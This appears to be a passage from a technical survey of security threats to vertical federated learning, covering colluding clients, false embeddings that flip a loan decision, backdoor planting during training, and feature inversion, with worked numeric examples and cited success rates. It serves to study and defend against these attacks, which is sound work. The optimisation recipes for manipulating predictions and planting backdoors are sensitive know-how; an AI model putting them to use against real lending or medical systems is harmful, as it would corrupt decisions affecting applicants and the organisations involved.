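If clients collude with the server under the standard protocol, they gain all the embeddings, the server model and the labels. *Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning* (2020) assumes that the attacker is the label holder, which can collude with some clients to infer the others' features. In the strongest case, all the other parties collude against one. With only two parties, the label holder has the same advantage without colluding.

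In Compressed-VFL, a client gains much less from colluding with the server during training, because the server has already sent it the embeddings. *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection* (2026), which concerns federated learning in general, describes a similar case. In its baseline protected only by differential privacy, if the server joins the coalition, the coalition's view stays the same, except that it now knows directly who the honest clients are. At prediction, though, the server in Compressed-VFL would be a valuable partner, because it receives every client's embedding for the new applicant.

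An outsider who obtains a released copy of the server model also has white-box knowledge of it, but can do little with it alone. The model takes embeddings as input, and the outsider controls no block and lacks the features and local models needed to produce embeddings. Yao and colleagues consider an outsider who intercepts the connections between some clients and the server and alters the embeddings sent over them. This attacker controls blocks but doesn't know the server model. A malicious client in a relaxed protocol knows the server model and also controls at least one block.

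### The dispute over realism

Some researchers think that attack papers assume clients know too much. Tan and colleagues describe black-box access as typical and criticise earlier attacks for assuming that a client has labelled samples or can see the server model's outputs. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* that the label holder need not tell clients what the model predicts or even how many classes it has. In their example, a maker of wearable devices supplies data to an insurer's underwriting model. They reviewed eleven published backdoor settings and concluded that none would be feasible for a client without knowledge of the task.

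Researchers who aim for realism disagree about what a realistic client knows:

| | Yao and colleagues | Tan and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | A Compressed-VFL client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of classes | Known | Known | Unknown | Known |
| Predictions | Full probabilities | Predicted label only | Responses seen after deployment | Depends on deployment |
| Training labels | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Known |
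| Server model | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Known |

Even the attack procedure that Zhao and colleagues consider practical needs some feedback. Their attacker learns what each class means by sending triggers after deployment and observing how the system responds, which a client that learned nothing about the predictions couldn't do.

Their criticism is strong for the standard protocol, but it doesn't cover protocols that share the server model and labels by design. An agency using Compressed-VFL could try to hide the task by giving clients the labels as bare codes, without saying that 1 means default. But a client that knew of a few customers who had defaulted could probably soon work this out by looking up their codes. Any client that takes part in a relaxed protocol receives the model, so the open question is how many organisations use such protocols.

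Another objection is that clients have little motive to cheat. *Privet* assumes that participants follow the protocol, on the grounds that privacy regulations strictly control how businesses behave. *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection* similarly trusts the server in its main threat model on the grounds that large, heavily regulated organisations tend to run servers. Companies in a VFL project also know who their partners are and can sign contracts with them, so a client that cheats risks being sued.

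These are good reasons to doubt that a bank or hospital would cheat as a matter of policy, but they apply less to a dishonest employee or a hacker. Tan and colleagues assume that every party trains honestly and that an attacker compromises one client afterwards, for example to change a loan applicant's rating from high risk to low risk. The applicant benefits, and the client may not know about the attack. *Privet* itself allows for all but one of the participants to be corrupted, but assumes that even corrupted participants follow the protocol.

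Collusion between companies also requires at least two of them to agree to it. Liu and colleagues expect VFL partners to cooperate rather than compete, since they usually come from different industries. This gives them less reason to sabotage one another, but it doesn't stop two of them from pooling data about a third. Duddu and colleagues suggest that attackers could profit by selling each other their results or sharing costs, and they cite cryptocurrency schemes and cybercrime markets as precedents. Those settings differ greatly from a contract between a hospital and an insurer. A coalition in VFL may more plausibly arise when a single intruder breaks into two clients or intercepts both their connections, since this requires no agreement between the companies.

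## Changing a prediction by sending false embeddings

An intruder who controls two of the four clients can target a single loan decision after training is over. When the agency asks about an applicant, the two clients send false embeddings that push the server model towards the answer the intruder wants. The other two clients are honest, and the server runs its model correctly. Whether the attack works depends on how heavily the server model relies on the corrupted clients and how well the intruder can calculate the model's response.

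### The attack as an optimisation problem

Let $C$ be the coalition. For a new applicant, let $h_k$ be the embedding that client $k$ would honestly send, and $z_k$ the one that a member of the coalition sends instead. A coalition that only wants to make the prediction wrong solves

$$\max_{z_C}\;\ell\big(\theta_0;\,z_C,\,h_{-C};\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad z_k\in\mathcal{B}_k\ \text{for every }k\in C$$

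where $h_{-C}$ is the honest embeddings of everyone else, $y$ is the correct label, and $\mathcal{B}_k$ is the set of values client $k$ is allowed to send. If the coalition wants a particular answer $t$, it minimises the loss for $t$ instead. Researchers call this a targeted attack. With only two classes, pushing the model away from one answer is the same as pushing it towards the other.

The set $\mathcal{B}_k$ can be a fixed range, since many local models only produce numbers between, say, −1 and 1, and the server could reject anything outside that range. It can also be all embeddings within a maximum distance of the honest one. Some attackers alter their raw data rather than the embedding, so they can only send embeddings that their local model produces from valid data.

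To solve the problem, the coalition needs the gradient of the loss with respect to its own blocks, $\partial\ell/\partial z_C$. With the server model, the other embeddings and the label, it can calculate this directly by the chain rule. It then repeats the step

$$z_C\leftarrow\Pi_{\mathcal{B}}\Big(z_C+\alpha\,\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial z_C}\Big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_{\mathcal{B}}$ moves any entry that has left its allowed range back to the nearest permitted value.

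A Compressed-VFL client already has most of the code for this attack, because its local training steps use the same gradient. Instead of updating its local model, the client changes the embedding in the direction that raises the loss. It can take thousands of steps without contacting anyone, and the server receives one embedding, as it would for any other applicant.

### Four clients and one decision

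Suppose each client sends a single number between −1 and 1. The server multiplies the four numbers by 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, adds up the results, and approves the loan if the sum is positive. For one applicant, the honest embeddings are 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5:

| Client | Weight | Honest embedding | Honest contribution | Lowest possible contribution | Largest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | −0.90 | 1.62 |
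| 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.42 | −0.70 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.50 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | −0.40 | 0.60 |

When all clients send their honest embeddings, the sum is 1.59, so the agency approves. The gradient of the sum with respect to each embedding is that client's weight. All four weights are positive, so any client that wants a rejection should send −1.

Whether a coalition can flip the decision depends more on its members' combined influence than on its size. Client 1 can flip it alone, by lowering the sum by 1.62, to −0.03. Client 2 alone can only lower the sum to 0.47, and client 4 alone to 0.99, but together they can lower it by 1.72, to −0.13, and the agency rejects the applicant. Clients 3 and 4 can't flip the decision together, because they can lower the sum by only 1.35, to 0.24.

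Colluding also makes the false embeddings less extreme. Client 1 has to send almost exactly −1 if it acts alone. If client 2 sends −0.4, client 1 can send −0.2, and the sum is still negative, at −0.01. Neither number is unusual for an honest client, so a server that checks for extreme values would probably miss both.

### When the other embeddings are unknown

These calculations use all four embeddings, but for a new applicant, clients 2 and 4 know only their own. The lowest they can contribute is −1.10, so they succeed if clients 1 and 3 together contribute no more than 1.10. Clients 1 and 3 actually contribute 0.97, but they could contribute as much as 1.40, so clients 2 and 4 can't tell in advance whether they will succeed.

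In Compressed-VFL, the coalition can estimate its chance of success from the embeddings of clients 1 and 3, which it received during training for nearly all past borrowers. It calculates $0.9h_1+0.5h_3$ for each borrower and counts how often the result is at most 1.10. If this holds for 850 out of 1,000 past borrowers, the estimate is 85%. That is probably too optimistic for this applicant, who looks creditworthy to clients 2 and 4 and so probably looks creditworthy to the others too. A better estimate uses only past borrowers whose data resemble the applicant's. The coalition should also use embeddings from the last rounds of training, because the local models that produced the earlier ones have since changed.

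With this server model, the coalition should send −1 whatever the others send, so the estimate affects only its confidence. With hidden layers, the best false embedding itself can depend on the unknown ones. For example, if the server multiplied the embeddings of clients 1 and 2 instead of adding them, client 2 could lower the result by sending −1 when client 1's number is positive, but would have to send 1 when it is negative. The coalition then has to choose embeddings that work well on average over $n$ recorded cases:

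$$\min_{z_C\in\mathcal{B}}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ell\big(\theta_0;\,z_C,\,h_{-C}^{\,j};\,t\big)$$

The four weights add up to 2.5, so any coalition with a combined weight above 1.25 can determine the decision for every applicant without estimating anything. Clients 1 and 4 have a combined weight of 1.3, so if both send −1, the other two can't bring the sum above −0.1. Clients 2 and 3 have a combined weight of 1.2, which is enough to reject this applicant but not every applicant.

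*ADI* (Pang, Yuan et al., 2022) studies single participants with this kind of power. It defines an adversarial dominating input as one that makes the model's output nearly constant, whatever the other participants' data. This is stricter than fixing the decision, because the score itself must barely change. The paper also describes a financial motive. VFL projects often pay participants according to how much their data contribute to each prediction, so a participant that dominates the prediction can claim most of the money.

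Pang and colleagues' attacker uses a small collection of the other participants' data to find such inputs. Ordinary adversarial perturbations don't have the same effect. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they made a universal perturbation, a single change that causes the model to misclassify about 90% of complete images. When the attacker applied it only to its own share of the features, none of its inputs passed a 95% threshold for dominance, compared with over 33.9% using Pang and colleagues' method.

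### Attackers that query the server

A client without the server model can estimate the gradient by sending slightly different embeddings and comparing the results. If client 2 could see the sum in the four-client example, it could send 0.61 and then 0.59. The sums would be 1.597 and 1.583, and dividing their difference of 0.014 by 0.02 gives 0.7, which is client 2's weight. A Compressed-VFL client can read this weight from its copy of the server model.

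Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Hijack Vertical Federated Learning Models As One Party*, use this method for a single malicious party that sees the predicted probabilities. Each estimate covers one entry of the embedding and takes two queries, and their default budget is 300 estimates. They point out that a lender may accept only one application per person in a given period, so an attacker can't experiment on the applicant it is targeting. Instead, it prepares a false embedding in advance, using other people from the same class, and sends it when the target applies.

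Qiu and colleagues' main experiments have two parties and vary the attacker's share of the features from 10% to 90%. Without any interference in training, the attack succeeded nearly 99% of the time on company bankruptcies, advertising clicks and film reviews once the attacker had more than 30% of the features. It succeeded less often on images. With half of each CIFAR-10 photograph, the attacker succeeded nearly 60% of the time, and on a set of facial expressions it needed 90% of each image to reach 99%. They suggest this is because a column in a table is useful by itself, whereas part of an image may not show a complete object. They also report that an attacker with only 10% of the features succeeded nearly 90% of the time after planting a signal during training.

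The attack's success also depends on the target class. An attacker with 30% of each CIFAR-10 image could change "horse" to "deer" 87% of the time, but to "automobile" only 0.01% of the time. Causing any wrong prediction is therefore much easier than causing a particular one.

Qiu and colleagues' optimisation puts no limit on the size of the false embedding, so a server could probably defend itself better than these results suggest. When the server normalised every embedding, the success rate on MNIST for an attacker with 30% of the features fell from 85% to zero, even though this attacker had also tampered with training. Attackers with more than half of the features still did well.

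### Choosing which clients to corrupt

An intruder who can break into only a few clients also has to choose which ones. Yao and colleagues (ICLR 2024) study this choice for an outside attacker who intercepts clients' connections. The attacker can query the server up to 2,000 times per sample and calculates the loss from the probabilities the server returns.

For a given set of clients, the attacker starts with a perturbation $\eta$ of their embeddings, adds random noise $\delta_j$ to it $n$ times, and observes the loss $L$ each time. It then estimates the gradient as

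$$\nabla_\eta L\approx\frac{1}{\sigma n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\delta_j\,L(\eta+\sigma\delta_j)$$

where $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. Noise that leads to a high loss gets more weight in the sum, so the estimate points roughly in the direction in which the loss rises.

Yao and colleagues treat the choice of clients as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to divide a limited number of plays between trying new slot machines, whose average payouts are unknown, and returning to good ones. Each possible set of clients is a machine, and the payout is the share of a batch on which the attack succeeds. Thompson sampling, a standard method for this problem, keeps a probability distribution for each machine's average payout, draws a random value from each distribution, and plays the machine with the highest value.

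This takes a long time when there are many combinations. For example, there are 3,276 ways to choose 3 clients out of 28. Yao and colleagues therefore ignore any set whose best results so far fall below the average result of the set that currently looks best. They prove that the expected number of attacks that use a set with no realistic chance of being best stays bounded, while under ordinary Thompson sampling it can grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

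The experiments covered six datasets of tables, images, text and mixed image features, with six to ten clients each. Targeted attacks succeeded 38% to 99% of the time, depending on the dataset, and corrupting the best set of clients worked much better than corrupting other sets. On FashionMNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothes, the attacker could corrupt two of seven clients. It began with a poor pair and settled on the best one after 140 rounds.

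This is also the only one of these experiments in which the attacker controls several clients at once. As it corrupted more clients, it succeeded more often and needed fewer queries to succeed on half of the samples. The result fits the four-client example, though the attacker is an outsider on the network, not a group of companies acting together.

An intruder in a relaxed protocol could skip most of the search. It could read the server's weights from inside client 4 and work out that client 1 or client 2, but not client 3, would be a useful second target for this applicant. If the server model were more complicated, the intruder could use the embeddings recorded during training to simulate the attack for each possible set of clients before breaking into any of them.

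### Attackers that build a substitute model

If the server returns no probabilities, or might notice thousands of queries, the attacker has to build its own approximation of the server model and hope that an embedding that changes the approximation's prediction also changes the server model's.

Liu and Jiang, in *Generic Adversarial Attack Framework Against Vertical Federated Learning*, which they presented at the IJCAI conference in 2025, describe how to do this with very little information. Their method, PGAC, is for a client that can't query the server and has neither labelled training data nor the other clients' inputs. It does have its own features and local model, the gradients it received during training, and a collection of labelled images from another source. For example, it might have product photos from a shop when the VFL system classifies webcam images. The attack has three parts:

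1. The attacker trains a proxy for the server model on its labelled images. It adjusts the embeddings so that images from the two sources look alike, gives less weight to classes that probably don't occur in the VFL system, and fits the proxy's gradients to those it received from the server.
2. It makes stand-ins for the other clients' inputs. It finds the regions of each image that matter most for classification, emphasises them, and produces copies at different strengths.
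3. It searches for a change to its own input that makes the proxy predict the target class and that also reduces the influence of the stand-ins.

Liu and Jiang compared PGAC with an attacker that trained its proxy on the real labelled data and used the other party's real inputs. They also adapted the attacks by Pang and colleagues and by Qiu and colleagues to work with images from another source. The default setting had two parties with half of each image, and the success rates were:

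| | Office-31 | ImageNet-Caltech | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy built from real data | 99.9% | 97.7% | 92.9% |
| PGAC | 95.6% | 93.8% | 89.4% |
| Pang and colleagues, adapted | 63.8% | 62.9% | 62.7% |
| Qiu and colleagues, adapted | 65.6% | 68.1% | 61.9% |

Real data improved PGAC's success rate by only three to four percentage points. On Office-31, a set of pictures of office objects, PGAC reached 85% with just 20 labelled images per class. Without the stand-ins, its success rate on Office-31 fell from 95.6% to 83.8%, although the proxy was equally accurate.

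In a test with 32 additional honest clients, PGAC's attacker had about 1.5% of the features and still succeeded 85% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the other papers' results. Qiu and colleagues found that their attacks did not perform well on CIFAR-10 when the attacker had 10% of the features, and Tan and colleagues found that attacks succeeded less often as the attacker's share shrank. PGAC's one test isn't enough to conclude that a client with very few features can usually control a prediction.

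Tan and colleagues' attack, VTarbel, also uses a substitute model, but it has to get past the server's detector as well. At the start, the attacker behaves honestly. It picks a small set of samples that together resemble its whole test set, submits them, and records which label the server returns for each or whether the server rejects it. It uses these records to fine-tune a surrogate, which consists of its own local model with a new output layer, and to train an imitation of the detector, $\phi_{\text{est}}$. For each remaining sample $x$, it then minimises

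$$J(x)=\text{CE}\big(f_{\text{sur}}(x),\,t\big)+\lambda\,\phi_{\text{est}}(x)$$

The first term is the surrogate's cross-entropy loss for the target class, the second is a penalty for looking suspicious, and $\lambda$ balances the two.

With two parties and a detector based on a neural network, VTarbel succeeded about 90% of the time in both CIFAR-10 tests and 91% of the time on a set of short questions, but only 39% of the time on flattened images of handwritten digits. The CIFAR-10 figures understate how well the attack works, because they include samples that the attacker submitted honestly. In the test with the ResNet-18 network, the attacker submitted 1,000 of its 10,000 samples honestly and reached 90.3% overall, so about 99% of the manipulated samples must have succeeded.

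### What a shared server model saves

A Compressed-VFL client receives most of what these attackers had to estimate or build:

| What the attacker needs | How attackers got it without the server model | Where a Compressed-VFL client gets it |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient for its own block | Up to 2,000 queries per sample (Yao and colleagues), or a proxy model (Liu and Jiang) | Its copy of the server model |
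| The other clients' embeddings | Edited images as stand-ins (Liu and Jiang) | The bundles from training, but not for new applicants |
| Labels | Images from another source (Liu and Jiang), or the server's predictions (Tan and colleagues) | The start of training |
| The detector's behaviour | About 1,000 honest submissions (Tan and colleagues) | Not shared, but possible to imitate |

None of these papers tests Compressed-VFL or a similar protocol in which clients receive the server model during training, so they don't measure how much more often a client succeeds if it has the model. The results for PGAC and VTarbel suggest that the gain may be small where a substitute model already works well. The main advantage of a shared model would then be that the attack takes less effort and is harder to notice, because the client needs no outside data and sends no test queries. The gain might be larger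 where substitutes did poorly, as VTarbel's did on handwritten digits.

The closest thing to a white-box test is a comparison in Tan and colleagues' paper, which ran Pang and colleagues' attack with access to the server model's parameters and the other party's raw features. A Compressed-VFL client has less access than that. On flattened pictures of clothes, the attack succeeded 97.8% of the time without a detector but only 16.2% with one. VTarbel succeeded 89.9% of the time against the same detector without knowing the server model. The white-box attack did worse because it optimised its inputs so hard that they looked abnormal, and it would probably have done much better with a penalty for suspicious inputs like VTarbel's.

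A client in a relaxed protocol may be able to work out such a penalty without the honest submissions. Tan and colleagues' server trains its detector on honest embeddings from the training phase. In Compressed-VFL, every client has compressed copies of those embeddings, along with the labels, so it could train a similar detector itself. It wouldn't have to match the server's type of detector, since the success rate of Tan and colleagues' attacker hardly changed when it imitated a different type. The attacker would face a different problem if the server repaired suspicious embeddings instead of rejecting them, as in the CoPur defence.

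Compression could hinder the attacker, depending on the method. When Tan and colleagues rounded the attacker's embeddings, much as scalar quantisation does, VTarbel still succeeded 91.6% of the time on CIFAR-10 with only five intervals. Keeping only the largest 10% of the entries, a form of top-$k$ sparsification, cut its success rate from 90.1% to 7.2%, but also reduced the model's accuracy from 92.4% to 78.2%. VTarbel's attacker hadn't planned for either change, but a Compressed-VFL client knows how it has to compress its embeddings, so it could account for the compression and choose an embedding that still works afterwards.

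## Planting backdoors during training

In a backdoor attack, a client creates a weakness in the server model during training, rather than exploiting an existing one as the false embeddings described so far do. The client sends embeddings that teach the model to link a pattern in the client's block, called the trigger, to a label the client chooses. After training, the client can add the trigger to any applicant's embedding to get that label.

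Liu and colleagues describe the aim as a model that does well on both its original task and the attacker's. If $T$ adds the trigger to client $k$'s embedding and $t$ is the target label, the attacker wants training to minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\ell\big(\theta_0;\,h_k^i,\,h_{-k}^i;\,y^i\big)+\ell\big(\theta_0;\,T(h_k^i),\,h_{-k}^i;\,t\big)\Big]$$

The server minimises only the first term. The client can make it minimise part of the second as well by adding the trigger to the records of people whose true label is already $t$. The client then relies on the server model to generalise from these people to everyone else.

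### A backdoor in a single weight

Suppose the hospital wants the agency to approve certain applicants, so its target label is 0 (no default). The hospital's embedding has a spare entry that is zero for every record the hospital embeds honestly, and the server's weight on that entry starts at zero. During training, the hospital sets the entry to 1 for borrowers who repaid.

For example, the model might predict a 30% chance of default for one such borrower. With the simple server model, the gradient for the spare weight is the prediction minus the label, times the entry, or $(0.30-0)\times 1=0.30$. With a learning rate of 0.1, one update lowers the weight from 0 to −0.03. If nothing else changes, the weight reaches about −3 after a little under 500 such updates.

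The applicant from the earlier example had a total of 1.2 and a 77% predicted chance of default. If the hospital sets the spare entry to 1, the total falls to −1.8 and the prediction to 14%. If it leaves the entry at zero, the prediction stays at 77%, so the agency sees nothing unusual when it tests the model on honest data.

If the hospital gets a label wrong and sets the entry for a borrower who defaulted, the gradient is $0.30-1=-0.70$ and the weight rises by 0.07, which undoes more than two correct choices.

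A one-off false embedding is limited by the client's existing influence. In the four-client example, client 4 could not reverse the decision alone because its weight was only 0.4. A backdoor can increase a client's influence for one pattern, which the client can reuse without a new calculation for each applicant. However, the attacker must interfere over many rounds of training, and the server can keep a record of everything the attacker sent.

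### The obstacles

Naseri, Han and De Cristofaro (2023) point out in *BadVFL* that a VFL client can't see or change the training labels. In horizontal federated learning, an attacker could add a trigger to the records of defaulters and relabel them as good borrowers. A VFL client has to find samples that already have the target label, so the BadVFL attack infers labels before planting the backdoor. The client also can't see the server model and holds only part of the input.

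| Obstacle under the standard protocol | Usual way round it | Does Compressed-VFL remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| The client doesn't know the labels | Infer them from gradients or features | Yes, every client has them |
| The client can't change the labels the server uses | Add the trigger only to samples with the target label | No, the client can change only its own copy |
| The client can't see the server model | Use the returned gradients or build a substitute | Yes, apart from compression and the server's latest steps |
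| The client's block has limited weight | Strengthen the trigger, improve the local model or collude | No |

A client that changes its own copy of the labels can still plant a backdoor in its local model. Liu and colleagues' survey describes an early attack in which the client replaces the gradient of a sample containing a trigger with that of a clean sample from the target class. A Compressed-VFL client calculates its own gradients, so it could train its local model on the wrong label instead. The local model would then turn a medical record containing the trigger into an embedding that the server model associates with the target class.

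Researchers have reported high success rates despite the obstacles. *Practical and General Backdoor Attacks against Vertical Federated Learning* (2023) reports over 93% with a trigger on 1% of the training data and no label information. Zhao and colleagues doubt that most such results hold under realistic conditions, and have built a benchmark, BVBench, to test attacks and defences more fairly.

### Colluding clients that agree on what to poison

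Lee, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Decentralized Backdoor Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning*, study several clients that plant one backdoor together. They have in mind an intruder who hijacks a few drones or sensors and connects them in a private network. The attackers don't know the server model or its loss function. They do have labels for a small set of samples, between 350 and 560 depending on the dataset. The attack has four steps:

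1. Each attacker sends its slice of every image to its direct neighbours in the private network.
2. Each attacker uses the slices it now has to train a model that recognises the target class, and lists the samples it is confident about.
3. The attacker with the most connections collects the lists, keeps the samples that a majority chose, and sends the result to the others.
4. When one of these samples comes up in training, each attacker may replace its slice with a synthetic one that resembles the target class and add its part of a bright patch, the trigger.

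The first three steps happen before VFL training starts and use nothing from the server. The synthetic slices in step 4 make the ordinary features less consistent, so the server model relies more on the patch. When the attackers kept their real slices, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 98% to 12%.

In the main tests, five of ten clients were attackers, all connected to one another, and they poisoned at most 1% of the samples. The attack succeeded 95% of the time on MNIST, 88% on Fashion-MNIST and 94% on CIFAR-10. In a related test on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it succeeded 92% of the time. Accuracy on clean images stayed within two percentage points of a backdoor-free model's. The attack also outperformed rival attacks on the fifth dataset, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes.

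One competing attack, from *Practical and General Backdoor Attacks*, reached 37%, 63% and 36% on the first three datasets. The other, VILLAIN (2023), adds its trigger directly to the embedding and reached 53%, 42% and 67%. Both were designed for a single attacker, so Lee and colleagues had to add voting and trigger-splitting. The comparison may therefore understate what attacks designed for collusion could do with the server's gradients.

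Agreement among the attackers made a large difference. Lee and colleagues tested a version in which each attacker added a small patch of its own, with and without the vote:

| | With voting | Without voting |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 74% | 0.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79% | 25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99% | 34% |
| SVHN | 74% | 24% |

Without a vote, the attackers poison different samples, so most poisoned samples contain only part of the trigger. The results varied a lot between runs (the SVHN figure with voting has a standard deviation of 49 points), but the effect of voting was in the same direction on all four datasets.

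Lee and colleagues also compared two, four and eight attackers on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, keeping the total trigger area at 32 pixels. Attack success generally rose with the number of attackers. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of coordination, because eight attackers also see and control more of each image than two do.

Success also generally rose with the number of connections. In a larger test with ten attackers among twenty clients, Lee and colleagues measured how much the attack changed the server model's gradients. When the attackers were connected in a line, each could share slices with at most two others, and no sample on MNIST or SVHN received enough votes, so the attackers poisoned nothing. The change in gradients grew quickly with the first extra connections, then levelled off well before every attacker was connected to every other.

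They also prove that, with suitably shrinking learning rates,

$$\min_{t}\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla F(\theta^{(t)})\big\|^2\;\le\;2K\,\delta(\rho)\quad\text{as the number of rounds grows,}$$

where $K$ is the number of parties, $\rho$ measures how well connected the attackers are, and $\delta(\rho)$ limits how far they can shift any party's gradient. Without an attack, the right-hand side is zero and training converges as usual. The proof assumes such a limit exists, and the expectation that it grows with $\rho$ rests on the measurements. Because the result is only an upper bound, it doesn't show that a better-connected coalition must do more damage.

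Much of this collusion would be unnecessary in Compressed-VFL, where every client has the labels. The attackers share slices and vote because they don't know the labels. If they did, they would only need to agree on a rule in advance, such as poisoning every fiftieth borrower who repaid, and they would all produce the same list without further contact. A thinly connected coalition should therefore do as well as a fully connected one, though having more blocks would still help.

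### HASSLE

*HASSLE* (He and Chang, 2025) considers a single malicious client. The client knows the number of classes, the identity of one training sample with the target label, and the gradients the server returns to it. It doesn't know the server model or the other parties' features, embeddings or gradients.

The client first uses its gradients to infer which other samples have the target label. Whenever one of them comes up, it sends the same adversarial embedding $h_{\text{adv}}$ in place of the honest one. It then subtracts the average of the gradients it receives for these samples:

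$$h_{\text{adv}}\leftarrow\text{clip}\big(h_{\text{adv}}-\overline{\partial\ell/\partial h_{\text{adv}}}\big)$$

Clipping keeps the embedding at the average length of the client's embeddings, so that it doesn't stand out. Because the samples truly have the target label, the client can use each gradient to make its embedding a stronger signal for that label. Meanwhile, the server model learns to rely on the signal.

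The client also pretrains its local model on its own unlabelled data to increase its influence on the prediction. Its embeddings are then more informative than the other clients' from the start, so the server model relies on them more. The joint model also becomes slightly more accurate on most of the datasets, which gives the server less reason to suspect an attack.

He and Chang divided the features equally among two, three or four parties, including the server. These are the success rates for the earliest start they tested:

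| | 2 parties | 3 parties | 4 parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.6% | 90.8% | 67.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 86.3% | 81.8% | 47.3% |
| ImageNette (larger photographs) | 99.8% | 100% | 93.9% |
| Income (census records) | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |

For comparison, they also tried a one-off attack in which the client trained normally and, at prediction time, sent the embedding of the one known target sample. With two parties, it succeeded 45% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 6% on Income. This is a weak version of a false-embedding attack because the client didn't optimise the embedding.

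The attacker's share of the data matters as well as the number of parties. With two parties, HASSLE did poorly on all three sets of photographs when the attacker held less than 30% of each image. Its success rate on ImageNette fell below 50%, although an attacker with a quarter of the image succeeded over 88% of the time when three other parties shared the rest. He and Chang suggest that the server model depends mainly on the party with the largest block, which makes one large partner harder to override than several small ones.

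### A backdoor without a trigger

Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is the Trigger Essential?* that a VFL attacker does not need to interfere with training, because the server requests its embeddings at every prediction. Their attacker acts alone, follows the protocol throughout training and records its own embeddings. It has one labelled sample per class and no knowledge of the server model.

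After training, it groups the recorded embeddings by class and finds the centre $c_t$ of the target class. It then sends

$$z=\eta\,c_t+\delta$$

where $\eta$ makes the embedding larger and $\delta$ is random noise that makes each one different. They recommend setting $\eta$ slightly above the number of honest clients per attacker, so an attacker facing three honest clients would use a little over 3.

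They call this a backdoor, but it plants nothing in the server model, so by the definition used here it is a one-off false embedding that the attacker prepares from training records. It is still a useful comparison because it did better than real backdoors in the same tests. With four clients, one of them the attacker, it succeeded 94% of the time on MNIST, 86% on Fashion-MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 89% on CINIC-10, another set of small photographs. Three trigger-based attacks, including VILLAIN and the one by Naseri and colleagues, all stayed below 12% on these datasets. The triggers worked well with two parties and on Criteo, a set of advertising records, where all four methods reached nearly 100% with three clients.

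With 32 clients, the triggerless attack still succeeded 54% of the time on CINIC-10. The attack depends on sending unusually large embeddings. When the server rejected any embedding larger than the largest it had seen from that client in training, the success rate fell to 0.1% on MNIST and 36% on CIFAR-10.

Liu, Lou and colleagues also tested an attacker that does interfere with training, by using a higher learning rate for its local model. When the honest clients used a rate of 0.01, raising the attacker's rate from 0.01 to 1 increased the attack's success on CINIC-10 from 48% to nearly 100%. A client can therefore gain influence without sending an obviously false embedding. In Compressed-VFL, a client could perhaps do the same by secretly taking more local steps than the protocol allows.

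### Whether relaxed sharing makes backdoors easier

The attacker has no shared server model in any experiment described here, so the claim that relaxed sharing helps the attacker rests on reasoning rather than a direct test, though some of the results are relevant to it.

He and Chang's comparison of attacks is the nearest test of how much correct labels help a backdoor attacker. For fairness, they gave the backdoor attackers a list of samples that truly had the target label. On CIFAR-10 with four parties, VILLAIN succeeded between 11% and 42% of the time, depending on when it started. It succeeded 8% of the time in Liu, Lou and colleagues' tests on the same dataset, where the attackers had to infer labels and got only about 21% right. The two set-ups differ in other ways, so labels may explain only part of the gap. Lee and colleagues found that their attack still worked when a fair number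 of labels were wrong.

A Compressed-VFL client already has the labels, so it could also start its attack in the first round, whereas an attacker that has to infer them must wait for several passes through the data. HASSLE's success rate on CIFAR-10 with four parties fell from 67% when it started after five passes to 53% after seven and 41% after nine.

Access to the server model and the other clients' embeddings would remove a limitation of HASSLE that He and Chang acknowledge. The attacker in HASSLE gets gradients only for samples with the target label, so it can't adjust its embedding for the cases it wants to change, in which the other parties' data point to a different answer. A Compressed-VFL client could optimise the trigger against the other clients' recorded embeddings for borrowers who defaulted, as it would optimise a one-off false embedding. It could also check after each round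 how well the backdoor was working.

Sharing doesn't give the attacker a larger block. In Compressed-VFL, clients return embeddings and never send updates to the server model, so even a client that knows every weight can change them only through its own block. HASSLE was less successful with four parties than with two, even though the attacker had correct labels. The $Q$ steps that the server takes on each mini-batch don't help the attacker either, because they repeat the honest samples as often as the poisoned ones. Sharing also gives honest clients a chance to catch the attacker, since they receive its embeddings and the labels and could notice a pattern that appears only for one class.

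The argument would differ for Xia and colleagues' protocol, in which clients with labels send gradients for the server model to a coordinator. A malicious client could falsify those gradients and alter the weights on every block, including the blocks of clients it doesn't control.

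## Recovering other parties' features and labels

An honest-but-curious client sends nothing false, but it can try to infer another client's features from the messages it receives, or the labels in protocols that keep them private. How much the embeddings in Compressed-VFL reveal depends mainly on what the attacker knows about the local models that produced them.

### Inverting an embedding

Suppose the bank has two features for each borrower and a linear local model with the rows $(2,1)$ and $(1,1)$:

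$$h=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x_1\\x_2\end{pmatrix}$$

For one borrower, the bank sends the embedding $(8,5)$. Anyone who knows the local model can write two equations for the bank's features, $2x_1+x_2=8$ and $x_1+x_2=5$. Subtracting the second from the first gives $x_1=3$, so $x_2=2$.

The hospital has the embedding but not the bank's local model, so it can't work out the bank's features. If the model passed its input through unchanged, the features would be $(8,5)$, but other models would give other features.

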